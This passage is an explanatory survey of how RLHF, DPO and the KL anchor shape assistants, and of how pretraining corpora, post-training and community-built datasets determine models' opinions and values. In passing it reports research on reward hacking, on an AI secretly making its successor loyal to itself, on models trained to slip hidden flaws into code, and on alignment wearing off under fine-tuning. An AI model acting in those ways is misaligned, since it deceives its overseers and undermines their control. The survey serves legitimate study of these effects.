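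A developer can also periodically replace the reference with a newer copy of the model, so the anchor moves as the model changes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in reinforcement learning, advises against this when the goal is to preserve the original model's abilities. It describes runs in which the reward kept rising while scores on separate tests fell, typically between steps 100 and 300, because the model was exploiting the reward function. It recommends a fixed reference and a β of at least 0.001. By the arithmetic above, a β of 0.001 could prevent some damage to a model's language, but a 75% to 25% split on Leeds would almost disappear.

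### The anchor inside DPO

DPO has no visible KL penalty, but it uses the same reference. Its inventors rearranged the solution above so that the reward is β ln(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. That term cancels when two answers are compared. If raters preferred answer *w* to answer *l*, the loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w|x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l|x)}\right)$$

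where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*t*</sup>). The loss rewards the model for raising the preferred answer relative to the reference, rather than for giving it a high probability outright. With unlimited comparisons and perfect training, DPO reaches the same solution as RLHF, including the 48% in Leeds.

In practice, the tie to the starting point is looser. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum, so nothing actively keeps the model close to its starting point during training, and DPO can overfit more easily than RLHF with an explicit penalty. Suppose the data contain a single comparison about Leeds, and the rater chose "no". The loss then keeps shrinking as the odds of "no" grow without limit, whatever the value of β.

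### What voting theory proves

Raters often disagree, so a reward model has to combine their judgments. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats this as a voting problem. In an idealised case with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, the reward model ranks answers by the Borda rule, an eighteenth-century voting method that here scores each answer by the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. This favours answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate.

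RLHF then multiplies each answer's probability in the reference model by a factor that is larger for answers with higher Borda scores. The raters influence only this factor, so an answer with the top Borda score can still be rare in the trained model if it was very rare in the reference model.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much value people can lose by this. They assume that everyone values each answer between 0 and 1, and that the model must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any such model could achieve to the average value of the model the method produces. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the highest possible average value, and 2 means people may get only half of it.

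The results depend on how consistently people choose the answer they value more. The researchers describe this with a number that can be called η. At η = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

when there are many possible answers. At η = 5 this is about 2.5. Without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this figure, or 6.4. With a KL limit, its worst case grows exponentially with η, and it has no bound at all under some ways of choosing which answers to compare. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

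The proof's example can be restated as a choice about transport in Leeds. Nearly everyone wants a tram line, would value more buses a little, and would get nothing from a congestion charge. A tiny minority wants only the charge. Most comparisons involve the tram line, which usually wins, but the charge beats it slightly more often than buses do because the minority reliably votes for the charge. The reward model therefore ranks the charge above buses. If the reference model almost never mentions trams, the KL limit prevents the trained model from switching to them. It then recommends the charge nearly every time, though almost everyone would rather have buses.

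This requires raters to compare answers that the reference model would hardly ever give. In the usual pipeline, the SFT model both generates the answers for comparison and serves as the reference, so the mismatch should be much smaller. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF's distortion can get when there is no mismatch.

An alternative called Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion, about 2.5 at η = 5, with any reference model and any KL limit. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed training a model so that people prefer its answers to those of any rival model at least half the time. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size compare three answers, and a majority of people prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Maximising a reward without a penalty always picks one answer,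 and a tiny change in the size of the groups changes which one. Nash learning gives each answer a probability of about a third.

With a KL limit, however, Nash learning requires both the model and the hypothetical models it competes against to stay near the reference, so its guarantee compares the result only with other models inside that limit. If the reference rules out the tram line, the loss to people who want one doesn't count towards any method's distortion. The theorems therefore measure how well a method uses the raters' judgments, given the reference, and leave out the loss caused by the reference itself.

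### Several reference models

A developer could use more than one reference, for example one model trained mostly on British news comments and another on market traders' forums. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) works out what happens when each reference has a weight α<sub>i</sub> and the weights add up to one. With the usual KL penalty, the solution is the same as if the developer had used a single reference proportional to

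$$\prod_i \pi_{\text{ref},i}(y|x)^{\alpha_i}$$

This is the logarithmic pool again, so any one reference model can rule out an answer. Reversing the KL divergence, so that it measures the distance from the references to the model, replaces the product with a weighted average. This is the linear pool, which keeps every answer that at least one reference supports.

The choice matters most for views that only one group holds. If the traders' model gives "move the market indoors" a probability of 10% and the other model gives it 0.001%, an equally weighted average gives it 5%, while the logarithmic pool gives it about 0.1%, before a small adjustment to make the probabilities sum to one. The common form of the penalty would therefore do little for a minority community whose views the other model had barely learned.

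Unlike the author weights in a corpus, the weights α<sub>i</sub> are explicit, so people could argue about them and change them. But the method needs references that differ in the relevant ways, and models trained on much the same web text may not. It also takes more computing resources, since every reference has to process every answer the model generates in training. Aryabhata 2's developers couldn't fit even one reference.

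### Protecting variety or keeping the old weights

The KL penalty does both, as an identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes clear:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the model's answers, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly, so this term protects variety. The second term favours answers that are already likely under the reference. In Leeds, each "yes" contributes ln 0.75, or −0.29, and each "no" contributes ln 0.25, or −1.39. "No" is less common in the reference, and this difference of ln 3 is why it needs extra reward to tie with "yes".

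The same paper proves that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the trained model does too. It concludes that the penalty prevents collapse onto a few answers, but this is true only in a weak sense. With a reward gap of 1 at β = 0.1, "yes" keeps a probability of about one in 7,300, so few users would ever see it.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the loss of variety often seen after reinforcement learning follows from the objective itself. The optimal model concentrates on the top-scoring answers when the penalty is weak and rewards differ, and keeps the reference model's imbalance between answers when rewards are equal. More computing power or better optimisation would only bring the model closer to these outcomes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward,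 which the KL penalty can counteract only if the developer tunes it carefully.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that without the KL penalty, a model's answers keep getting less varied as training goes on. The penalty preserves some of the base model's variety, but the model does less well on the training tasks. It is worth using when the base model is already capable, but it may keep a weak one from learning. These results come from planning tasks with right and wrong answers, so they don't measure the loss of opinions.

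GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward instead of the penalty. Their method sets a threshold for a good answer and gives a bonus to each good answer that is less likely under the reference model than the most likely good answer. The bonus is just large enough to cancel the difference. If "yes" and "no" both pass the threshold with equal rewards, "no" gets a bonus of β ln 3 and each answer ends up with a probability of 50%. In tests on language models and on models that design molecules, this improved both the quality and the variety of the output.

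Splitting the answers evenly would still not give each person an equal say, because 35% of the hundred people who wrote about Leeds said yes. If the reference model answers yes 75% of the time, matching that 35% would require the reward for no to exceed the reward for yes by about 1.72β. A developer could work out that figure only by knowing how many people had written the comments.

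## Does post-training override the corpus or build on it?

Suppose a developer trains two base models. In one model's corpus, 75% of the text about Leeds supports closing the centre to cars, and in the other's, 35% does. The developer then gives both models the same post-training. If post-training overrides the corpus, the two assistants will answer alike. If it builds on the corpus, some of the gap will remain. A simple measure is

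$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{difference after post-training}}{\text{difference before post-training}}$$

which is 0 if post-training removes the whole gap and 1 if it removes none of it. If the two assistants end up supporting the closure 60% and 50% of the time, persistence is 10/40, or 0.25.

The two answers also lead to different predictions about a single model. If post-training overrides the corpus, a base model's leanings are a poor guide to those of the assistant built from it, and a developer can change the assistant's opinions by changing the post-training data. If post-training builds on the corpus, the assistant should lean the way its base model did, and the base model's tendencies should return when further training disturbs the assistant.

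Most studies vary either the corpus or the post-training, but not both. Some compare a base model with the assistant trained from it, which can't show what a different corpus would have led to. Others vary the corpus but keep the post-training fixed, so the effect of different post-training remains unknown.

### Taking sides between countries

The strongest evidence that post-training overrides the corpus concerns international disputes. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared the base and chat versions of seven open models, three from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. Each question described an incident between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which had acted more justifiably. They used 28 pairs of countries and varied which country was the aggressor and which the question named first. They also asked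 which country had acted *less* justifiably, and kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which most models' answers switched to the other country.

They measured how much a model favours China in log-odds, where 0 is neutral and +3 means odds of about 20 to 1 in China's favour. The four Chinese models scored as follows in English.

| Model | Developer | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
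| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen went from roughly neutral to strongly favouring China, which multiplied the odds by about 21. GLM and Baichuan also moved towards China but ended near neutral, and Yi moved away from it. The three Western models, from Mistral, Meta and Google, all moved against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Six of the seven developers' models therefore shifted towards the developer's side, if any move away from China counts as a move towards the Western side. The chat version of Mistral, a French model, disfavoured France when asked in English (−1.46) and mildly favoured it when asked in French (+0.45).

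Six out of seven is weak evidence of a general rule. Seven tosses of a fair coin would give at least that uneven a split, in either direction, 12.5% of the time (p = 0.125). A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032, but Qwen's shift is by far the largest. GLM is also a doubtful case. Its base version, unlike the others, already had strong preferences between countries, and post-training reduced them. Bladon and Bent suspect that this "base" model had already been trained on instructions. Without GLM, the count is five out of six, and six coin tosses would give at least that uneven a split about 22% of the time.

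The other six base models all leaned slightly against China. The strongest lean, −0.73, means odds of about 2 to 1. Base models may also have leanings that a choice between A and B doesn't reveal. Mistral's base model gave the two letters a combined probability of only 0.04%, so its score is almost uninformative. Qwen's base model put nearly all its probability on the two letters, which makes it the most convincing case. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that in general they can't tell whether post-training creates a bias or makes an existing one visible to their test. All seven models are also small, with seven to nine billion weights.

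Even Qwen's preference depends on the format. When it had to explain its reasoning briefly before choosing, it sided with China only about half the time, although its probabilities still leaned toward China. A person reading its written answers would probably notice less bias than they would expect from the +2.91.

*The political preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) showed a similar contrast between neutral base models and opinionated assistants in questionnaire results. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and a base model can score near the centre by answering incoherently.

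### The first few thousand examples

Comparing a base model with its finished assistant doesn't show which part of post-training caused the differences between them, so Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, saved copies of several Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models throughout post-training. They asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, including whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify the stance of each answer as support, neutral or oppose. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

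The models changed most during SFT, and the change came early. Training the smallest Llama on WildChat, a popular dataset of people's conversations with ChatGPT, raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share was already near its peak after 9% of the training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a popular set of instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model generated, raised neutral answers by only 1 point and supportive ones by 15.

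These shifts match the data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Both datasets' creators wanted to teach models to follow instructions. They didn't set out to teach a view on immigration, but models learned a stance from the examples too. Since an OpenAI model wrote the answers in both datasets, the new model partly inherited an older assistant's habits.

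This is good evidence that a modest amount of SFT can change a model's default answers, but weaker evidence that it replaces the model's opinions, because "neutral" describes a way of answering as much as a view. A model that learns to list both sides of the immigration debate may still lean the way its base model did if a user insists on a choice. The study didn't test this.

Preference optimization changed the models much less. Bhatia and colleagues trained them further on two widely used preference datasets, using DPO, SimPO (a relative of DPO that has no reference model) and PPO, the traditional reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. They describe the resulting changes as minimal, which slightly understates them. Most were under 15 points, but SimPO raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points.

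This is probably because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. If both answers welcome immigration, the rater's choice between them doesn't push the model toward either stance. To test this explanation, the team had a model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then labelled one side as preferred throughout. With these pairs, DPO strongly amplified support for immigration when support was the preferred side. When opposition was preferred, DPO moved the model only partway toward it, because the model had rarely opposed immigration after SFT.

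PPO hardly moved the model on immigration even with these data, probably because the KL penalty held it close to the SFT model. Lowering β allowed more drift under PPO, as the formula predicts. The paper reports the opposite for DPO, which the formula doesn't explain.

*Value Drifts* starts with finished base models and doesn't vary their pretraining. It shows that SFT data can shift a given model in different directions, but not how much the model's final answers depend on the pretraining corpus.

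### Subjects that post-training rarely covers

Some subjects hardly come up in post-training. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tag 5.6 million texts for cultural content, which includes customs, social norms, local foods and holidays, and stereotypes about groups. The table shows the share of such texts in a typical dataset for each stage.

| Stage | Dataset | Share with cultural content |
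|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65% |
| SFT | Dolci Instruct, used for Olmo 3 | 12% |
| Preference optimization | UltraFeedback | 18% |
| Reasoning training | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

The drop after pretraining is large, but the 65% doesn't describe a corpus that anyone trains on. The team took 100,000 English documents and about 10,000 in each of the other languages, so English made up only 12% of the sample. The tagger read whole documents in the pretraining data but only users' prompts in the post-training data, and a long web page has more chances to mention a festival than a one-line request. Human annotators also disagreed considerably about what counts as cultural, with agreement scores from 0.24 to 0.57, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

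Mathematics accounts for some of the drop, since it makes up 42% of the tagged SFT examples. But the paper's figures imply that if the SFT data had the same mix of subjects as the pretraining sample, its cultural share would be about 26%, still well below 65%. Even prompts about the arts and humanities mention culture less often than web pages on the same subjects.

If post-training data contains little about Ethiopian weddings, an assistant's description of one presumably comes from the corpus. Months of training on algebra may also make the model worse at recalling such things. Sahu and colleagues measured the data rather than what models forget, and leave this question open.

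They did find that the way post-training presents cultural examples matters. Adding labels for culture, place and subject to a small model's SFT data raised its accuracy on a test of social norms by 8 points compared with training on the same data without labels, but lowered its score on a test of everyday cultural knowledge by 1 point. Giving a finished assistant extra training on the cultural examples alone raised its social norms score by only 0.2 points and lowered its mathematics score by 5 points.

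### Different corpora, same post-training

The more direct test is to change the corpus and keep the post-training the same. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this for writing about AI. Novelists, journalists and safety researchers have described many AI systems that lie to people or seize power, and a model trained on their work might predict that an AI assistant will do the same.

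The team trained four models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. One got ordinary web text, and another got the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The team then gave each model scenarios with two options. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad option. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the first column but not those in the second.

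| Training text | Scenarios in the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the most relevant to human authors. Removing what people had written about AI made the model less likely to predict that an AI would misbehave. (The filter also removed stories about other menacing non-human characters, and the team filled the gap by repeating other pages, so the two corpora differ in more than one way.)

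All four models then went through the same post-training: SFT on 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 34% of the time, and the one trained with added stories of good behaviour chose it 9% of the time. The gap was 25 points, compared with 36 before post-training, which gives a persistence of about 0.7. This figure is rough because the prompts used before and after post-training were different.

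The stories of bad behaviour had no such lasting effect. After post-training, the model trained on them chose the bad option less often than the model trained on ordinary text, reversing the original gap. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct bad behaviour more easily when a model has been trained on many examples of it. They also note that their post-training data dealt mostly with harmful user requests and hardly at all with deception or power-seeking by AI systems. The persistence of 0.7 was therefore measured on a subject that post-training barely covered, and more targeted post-training might have closed the gap.

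### Early values and late values

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters when a model is trained on the text. They took 500 billion tokens from Olmo 3's corpus and had another model write short first-person comments on about a tenth of the documents. The comments judged each document against a written constitution, a list of principles for how an AI should behave, and added only 0.55% to the training text. One model with three billion parameters was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, a second only in the last stage of pretraining, and a third not at all. All three then had the same SFT.

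On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, the model trained on the comments throughout chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model trained on them only late. The late-trained model did no better than the one never trained on them. When asked to choose between values, the model trained on the comments throughout put truthfulness and justice first, while the other two put learning and creativity first. In a smaller model trained on a fifth as much text, the advantage of including the comments from the start was only about 4 points, so the effect may grow with scale. Adding the comments late worked at least as well for getting a model to refuse harmful requests despite tricks meant to bypass its safeguards.

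The team also varied the post-training. One version of SFT used answers in the same first-person, principled manner as the comments, and the other used ordinary answers to the same prompts. The model that saw the comments early in pretraining had an advantage on the dilemmas only after SFT on the matching answers. Pretraining had given the model a set of values, but whether the assistant used them depended on post-training.

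In another experiment, the researchers removed every SFT example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early reader still cited that article, on average 21% as often as it did with the full SFT data. A model that had never read the comments never cited it. Some of the assistant's behavior therefore came from pretraining, without any post-training examples of it.

Minder and colleagues used small models and no preference optimization or reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested a longer and more realistic kind of post-training on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The experiment used 230,000 of Tice's documents. After ordinary pretraining, one copy of the model trained on the stories of good behaviour, another on the stories of bad behaviour and a third on neither. All three then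 went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, with no safety training.

On multiple-choice scenarios like those in the documents, the three copies still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than Tice's team had found. (According to the post's introduction, even these effects tend to disappear after reasoning training, but its results section is less negative.) The ranking did not hold in tests less like the documents. In most of the chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad stories scored about the same. In tests where the model acted as an agent, writing code or carrying out tasks, all three had similar average scores. On some tests, the copy trained on bad stories behaved best.

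This is the most serious evidence against persistence, because developers of leading assistants rely heavily on reinforcement learning. But the model was trained on the stories only after pretraining, and the timing result in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* suggests that training on them earlier might have had a more lasting effect. OpenAI also mentions this possibility, and says that 340 million tokens of stories may have been too few.

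### Does alignment wear off?

If post-training is a thin layer over the corpus, more training should wear it away. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the term "elasticity" for the tendency of aligned models to return to their pretrained state. When they fine-tuned aligned models towards the opposite behaviour, the aligned behaviour declined quickly at first, then more slowly once the models were close to their pretrained state. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining text.

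To explain this, the researchers treat a model as a program that compresses all its training data and has limited room. They derive a relationship like the one for springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a stiff spring less than a loose one:

$$F \propto |D_i| \cdot \Delta \mathrm{KL}_i$$

Here *|D<sub>i</sub>|* is the size of a dataset and ΔKL<sub>i</sub> is how far new training moves the model away from that dataset. The product is the same for every dataset, so the model moves furthest from the smallest one. Olmo 3's pretraining used about 130 times as many tokens as its post-training, so by this formula new training would move the model about 130 times as far from its post-training data as from its corpus.

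That number is hard to take literally because the theorem assumes that the model compresses all the datasets together, so the order of training makes no difference. In practice, post-training comes last and has more influence per token. The theory supports the claim that alignment is fragile better than it supports any particular ratio.

A model that loses post-trained behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, hasn't necessarily gone back to the opinions in its corpus. Minder's team trained their finished assistants on 60,000 chemistry examples. Afterwards, one set of harmful requests succeeded 20 to 60% of the time, depending on the model, up from about 2%. Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples to the chemistry brought the rate back to about 2%. Every model also did worse on the moral dilemmas, but the early readers still did better than the others.

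Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different explanation for the fragility. They split the effect of each training step into a driving force from the new data and a rebound force from the model's own current probabilities. In the simplest case, the rebound force is

$$-\pi^{+}\sum_i (\tilde{\pi}^{+}_i)^2 + \pi^{-}\sum_i (\tilde{\pi}^{-}_i)^2$$

where π<sup>+</sup> and π<sup>−</sup> are the probabilities that the model will give an aligned or a misaligned answer. Each sum is larger when answers of that kind concentrate on a few tokens. If both sums are 0.5, a model that gives aligned answers 90% of the time has a rebound force of −0.4, and one that gives them 10% of the time has a force of +0.4. The force pushes back from either extreme. On this account, a strongly misaligned model is fragile too, and the rebound need not be a pull towards the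 corpus.

Huang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning leaves traces after its visible effects have faded. They aligned models, weakened the alignment with other training, then aligned them again, and the second alignment went faster. The same happened when they trained models to produce positive or negative sentiment. So besides what it inherits from the corpus, an assistant can carry traces of earlier rounds of post-training that no longer show in its answers.

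### Choosing a character

The persona selection model describes post-training as selecting and refining one of many characters learned in pretraining. In this account, each post-training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. This suggests how post-training could change a model's answers a great deal and still depend on the corpus.

This would explain some puzzling experiments. When researchers fine-tune a model to slip security flaws into code without telling the user, it may also start saying that it wants to harm people, though nothing in the fine-tuning data mentions this. In the corpus, someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. The training doesn't have this broad effect if the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, since the model is then just following instructions. In another experiment, a model was trained on statements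 that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to be Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside models. Tools that pick out concepts in a base model's internal activity usually work on the assistant trained from it as well. In GPT-4o, the internal feature that best controlled the malicious behaviour was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Other researchers found a direction in several models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. If that is right, the Assistant's character draws a good deal on the consultants, teachers and other professionals who wrote or appeared in the corpus.

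Marks and colleagues describe several gaps in the evidence. Features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overcount them. Post-training also changes more than what the Assistant says. In one test, the user's message described a coin flip that would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one, and stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, continuing the user's message, tended to write that the coin landed on the task the Assistant prefers. Its base model gave both results about the same probability. If post-training had changed only the Assistant's character, it shouldn't have affected the result of the flip.

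The account is also so flexible that it is hard to refute. When an assistant makes a mistake no person would make, such as saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is playing a human-like character badly. They may be right, but an explanation that fits both human-like and bizarre behaviour predicts less than it seems to. They also expect that much more reinforcement learning could produce goals that don't belong to any character in the corpus. Their impression is that this didn't happen noticeably in 2025, when post-training grew a great deal, but they offer no measurement.

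### How the findings fit together

Most of these results make sense if post-training sets the default answers on the subjects it covers, using concepts and characters that the model learned from the corpus. One of Bladon and Bent's experiments shows both at work. They replaced the real countries with invented ones, and Qwen's chat version favoured "Zhaodong" most and "Bretherland" least. Its post-training is unlikely to have included disputes between those two. Post-training gave Qwen the preference, and the corpus had taught it which names sound Chinese. (Zhaodong is also a real city in north-eastern China, so the name isn't a pure test of sound.)

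A neutral base model is also consistent with this account. Its score can be near zero because it averages over many writers who side with China and many who side against it. Post-training can then produce a partisan assistant by making one kind of writer the default.

An assistant that lists arguments on both sides of the Leeds question no longer reflects its base model's 75% for yes. But the arguments, about late buses, lost trade and parking for disabled visitors, would still come largely from people who had written about such schemes. If a user asked for a speech by an angry market trader, the assistant would have to rely on what traders had written.

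How much of the corpus's influence persists probably depends on what post-training covers. In *Value Drifts*, ordinary preference data, which rarely contrast one stance with another, barely changed the models' stances, while data that did contrast them had a large effect under DPO. The effect of Tice's stories of good behaviour lasted through post-training that hardly covered their subject. The copies of Llama trained on scripted Chinese news also kept their slant through instruction training in English, which probably included little about China's government.

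Some of the findings still conflict. Olmo 3's base model already leaned the same way as its assistant on all eight policy issues, but Qwen's base model showed none of the chat version's preference for China. The topics tested may explain the difference, if Alibaba trained its model on questions about China and the Olmo team had no particular interest in changing its model's views on taxes or migration. Alibaba hasn't published enough about its post-training for outsiders to check.

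The studies also had conflicting results on timing. Tice's team got almost the same result by adding the stories only at the end of pretraining (15.2% bad choices after post-training) as by including them throughout (13.2%). In Minder's experiment, adding comments late had no effect on the model's answers to the dilemmas. One possible reason is that Tice's documents described many of the test scenarios, and late training may be enough to teach a model about familiar situations but not to give it values that it applies elsewhere. OpenAI's results are consistent with this, since the effect of late stories faded as the tests became less familiar. But the experiments also differ in model size, type of text and post-training, any of which could explain the conflict.

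Reinforcement learning is the largest unknown. Minder and colleagues note that some companies already use about as much computing power for it as for pretraining. Of the experiments that vary the training text, only OpenAI's included reinforcement learning, and that text consisted of stories about AI systems. No experiment covered here tracks the political or cultural opinions of a corpus's human authors through post-training on that scale.

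## What happens when a community builds its own corpus?

A country or language community with little text in the large web corpora can collect its own. Some of these projects are national or regional and largely publicly funded, while others are international collaborations between researchers. In a few projects, the speakers of the language control the data. How much the new text affects a model depends partly on whether the project trains a new model or further trains an existing one.

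### Starting from scratch or from someone else's model

Developers who train a model from scratch choose every document it learns from. In continued pretraining, they take an existing base model and train it on new text with the same next-token loss. In fine-tuning, they change only the post-training. Both methods cost far less than training from scratch, but the model keeps much of what it learned from the people who wrote its earlier training text.

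Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre trained their model, Apertus, from scratch. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe a corpus of 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not in English. They kept the other languages in roughly the proportions found on the web. Russian supplies 13.3% of the documents in the main non-English source, Mandarin 12.7% and German 9.4%. The 1,771 languages outside the top 40 together make up 2.4% of that source's documents, or very roughly 1% of the whole corpus.

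The current version, Apertus 1.5, came out in July 2026 and added image understanding and a longer context, according to the nonprofit Public AI, which offers free public access to it. *One year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, but that weaknesses on key tasks still make it less competitive.

AI Singapore, a national research programme, built its latest Southeast Asian models on Nemotron 3, a family of open models from the American chip company Nvidia. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports that pretraining continued on 150 billion tokens for the model with 30 billion weights and on 33.5 billion tokens for the one with 120 billion. The smaller model's run took less than five days on 32 graphics processors, while Apertus needed up to 4,096 processors. The training data included question-and-answer text in Southeast Asian languages, reasoning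 and code data, and translations to and from English. An earlier version, SEA-LION 3.5, used 200 billion tokens, of which 55% were in ten Asian languages, 25% in English and 20% in code, according to *OpenSeal* (2026).

Latam-GPT, led by Chile's national AI centre, launched in February 2026. Gabriel Boric, then Chile's president, said it was "strategic and urgent" for Latin America to take part in developing AI, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. The project involved about 60 institutions from 15 countries, and its corpus holds more than 300 billion tokens, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026).

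*Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) reports that the developers used that corpus to continue training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and lists the languages as Spanish, English and Portuguese. Meta had already trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the new text makes up about 2% of the total. It probably has more than 2% of the influence because it came last. But on subjects the new text hardly covers, the model still depends on the people who wrote Llama's original corpus.

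Volunteers without a supercomputer can still write fine-tuning data. *The #Somos600M Project* (2024) describes how Spanish speakers used a hackathon and a collection campaign to build a large set of instructions, then invited organizations with more computing power to train models on it.

### A corpus chosen by its speakers

In 2021 and 2022, more than a thousand researchers built the model BLOOM through BigScience, a collaboration coordinated by the company Hugging Face. They trained it from scratch on a corpus called ROOTS, which *Advancing Equitable AI* (2025) puts at about 1.5 terabytes of text in 46 human languages.

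BigScience began with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and looked for fluent speakers of each. Three or more participants fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to choose sources and guide the cleaning of the text. Participants chose and documented the sources of about 62% of ROOTS, the project's corpus, and the rest came from a filtered web crawl. They asked the owners of some sources, including the French newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission.

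The choice of languages depended on who volunteered. BLOOM covers Basque and Catalan but not German, Russian or Japanese. English still supplied about 30% of the corpus, while some twenty languages of sub-Saharan Africa together supplied about 0.03%. Speakers of those African languages could choose from only the few texts available.

BLOOM trained on about 366 billion tokens, roughly a fortieth of what Apertus used, and newer models soon overtook it. Aya, a project by the Canadian company Cohere's research lab, also recruited speakers. By 2024, about 3,000 volunteers in 119 countries had written or edited prompts and answers in 65 languages. The first Aya model was a fine-tuned version of an older Google model, so the volunteers' work was added to a model already trained on a corpus they had not chosen.

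### Who may use the data

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted software that could transcribe Māori speech. In 2018 it ran a ten-day campaign in which about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of themselves reading aloud. Under its *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licence, it looks after the recordings for the people who gave them, rather than treating them as its property, and grants access only for work that respects Māori values and benefits Māori. The speech collection is far too small to pretrain a language model, but it is one of the clearest examples of a community deciding who may train on its data.

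The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, state the same idea in general terms. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The alliance wrote them to complement the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A corpus can follow the FAIR principles without following CARE. For example, a freely downloadable collection of web pages in a small language is easy to reuse, but the language's speakers may have had no say in making it and may get nothing from it.

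Masakhane, a network of African researchers founded in 2019, relies on participation more than on restricting access. Its early work on machine translation involved more than 400 people from at least 20 countries, including translators and speakers with no training in computer science. They produced translation benchmarks for over 30 African languages, and speakers of those languages judged the output. Masakhane publishes most of its work openly, which helps other African researchers but also lets any foreign company use it.

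The table compares Apertus, BLOOM and Te Hiku Media on four points.

| | Apertus | BLOOM | Te Hiku Media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the material | University researchers, from existing web datasets | Participants for most of it, a web crawl for the rest | A Māori organization and the people who record themselves |
| Whose consent counts | Website owners, who can opt out | Some owners of sources | Each speaker |
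| How languages are weighted | About 40% non-English, divided much as on the web | By how much text participants and the crawl supplied | Māori comes first |
| Who controls access | Anyone can download the model and rebuild the corpus | Anyone can download the model, with limits on use; access to the corpus is restricted | Te Hiku Media, as guardian |

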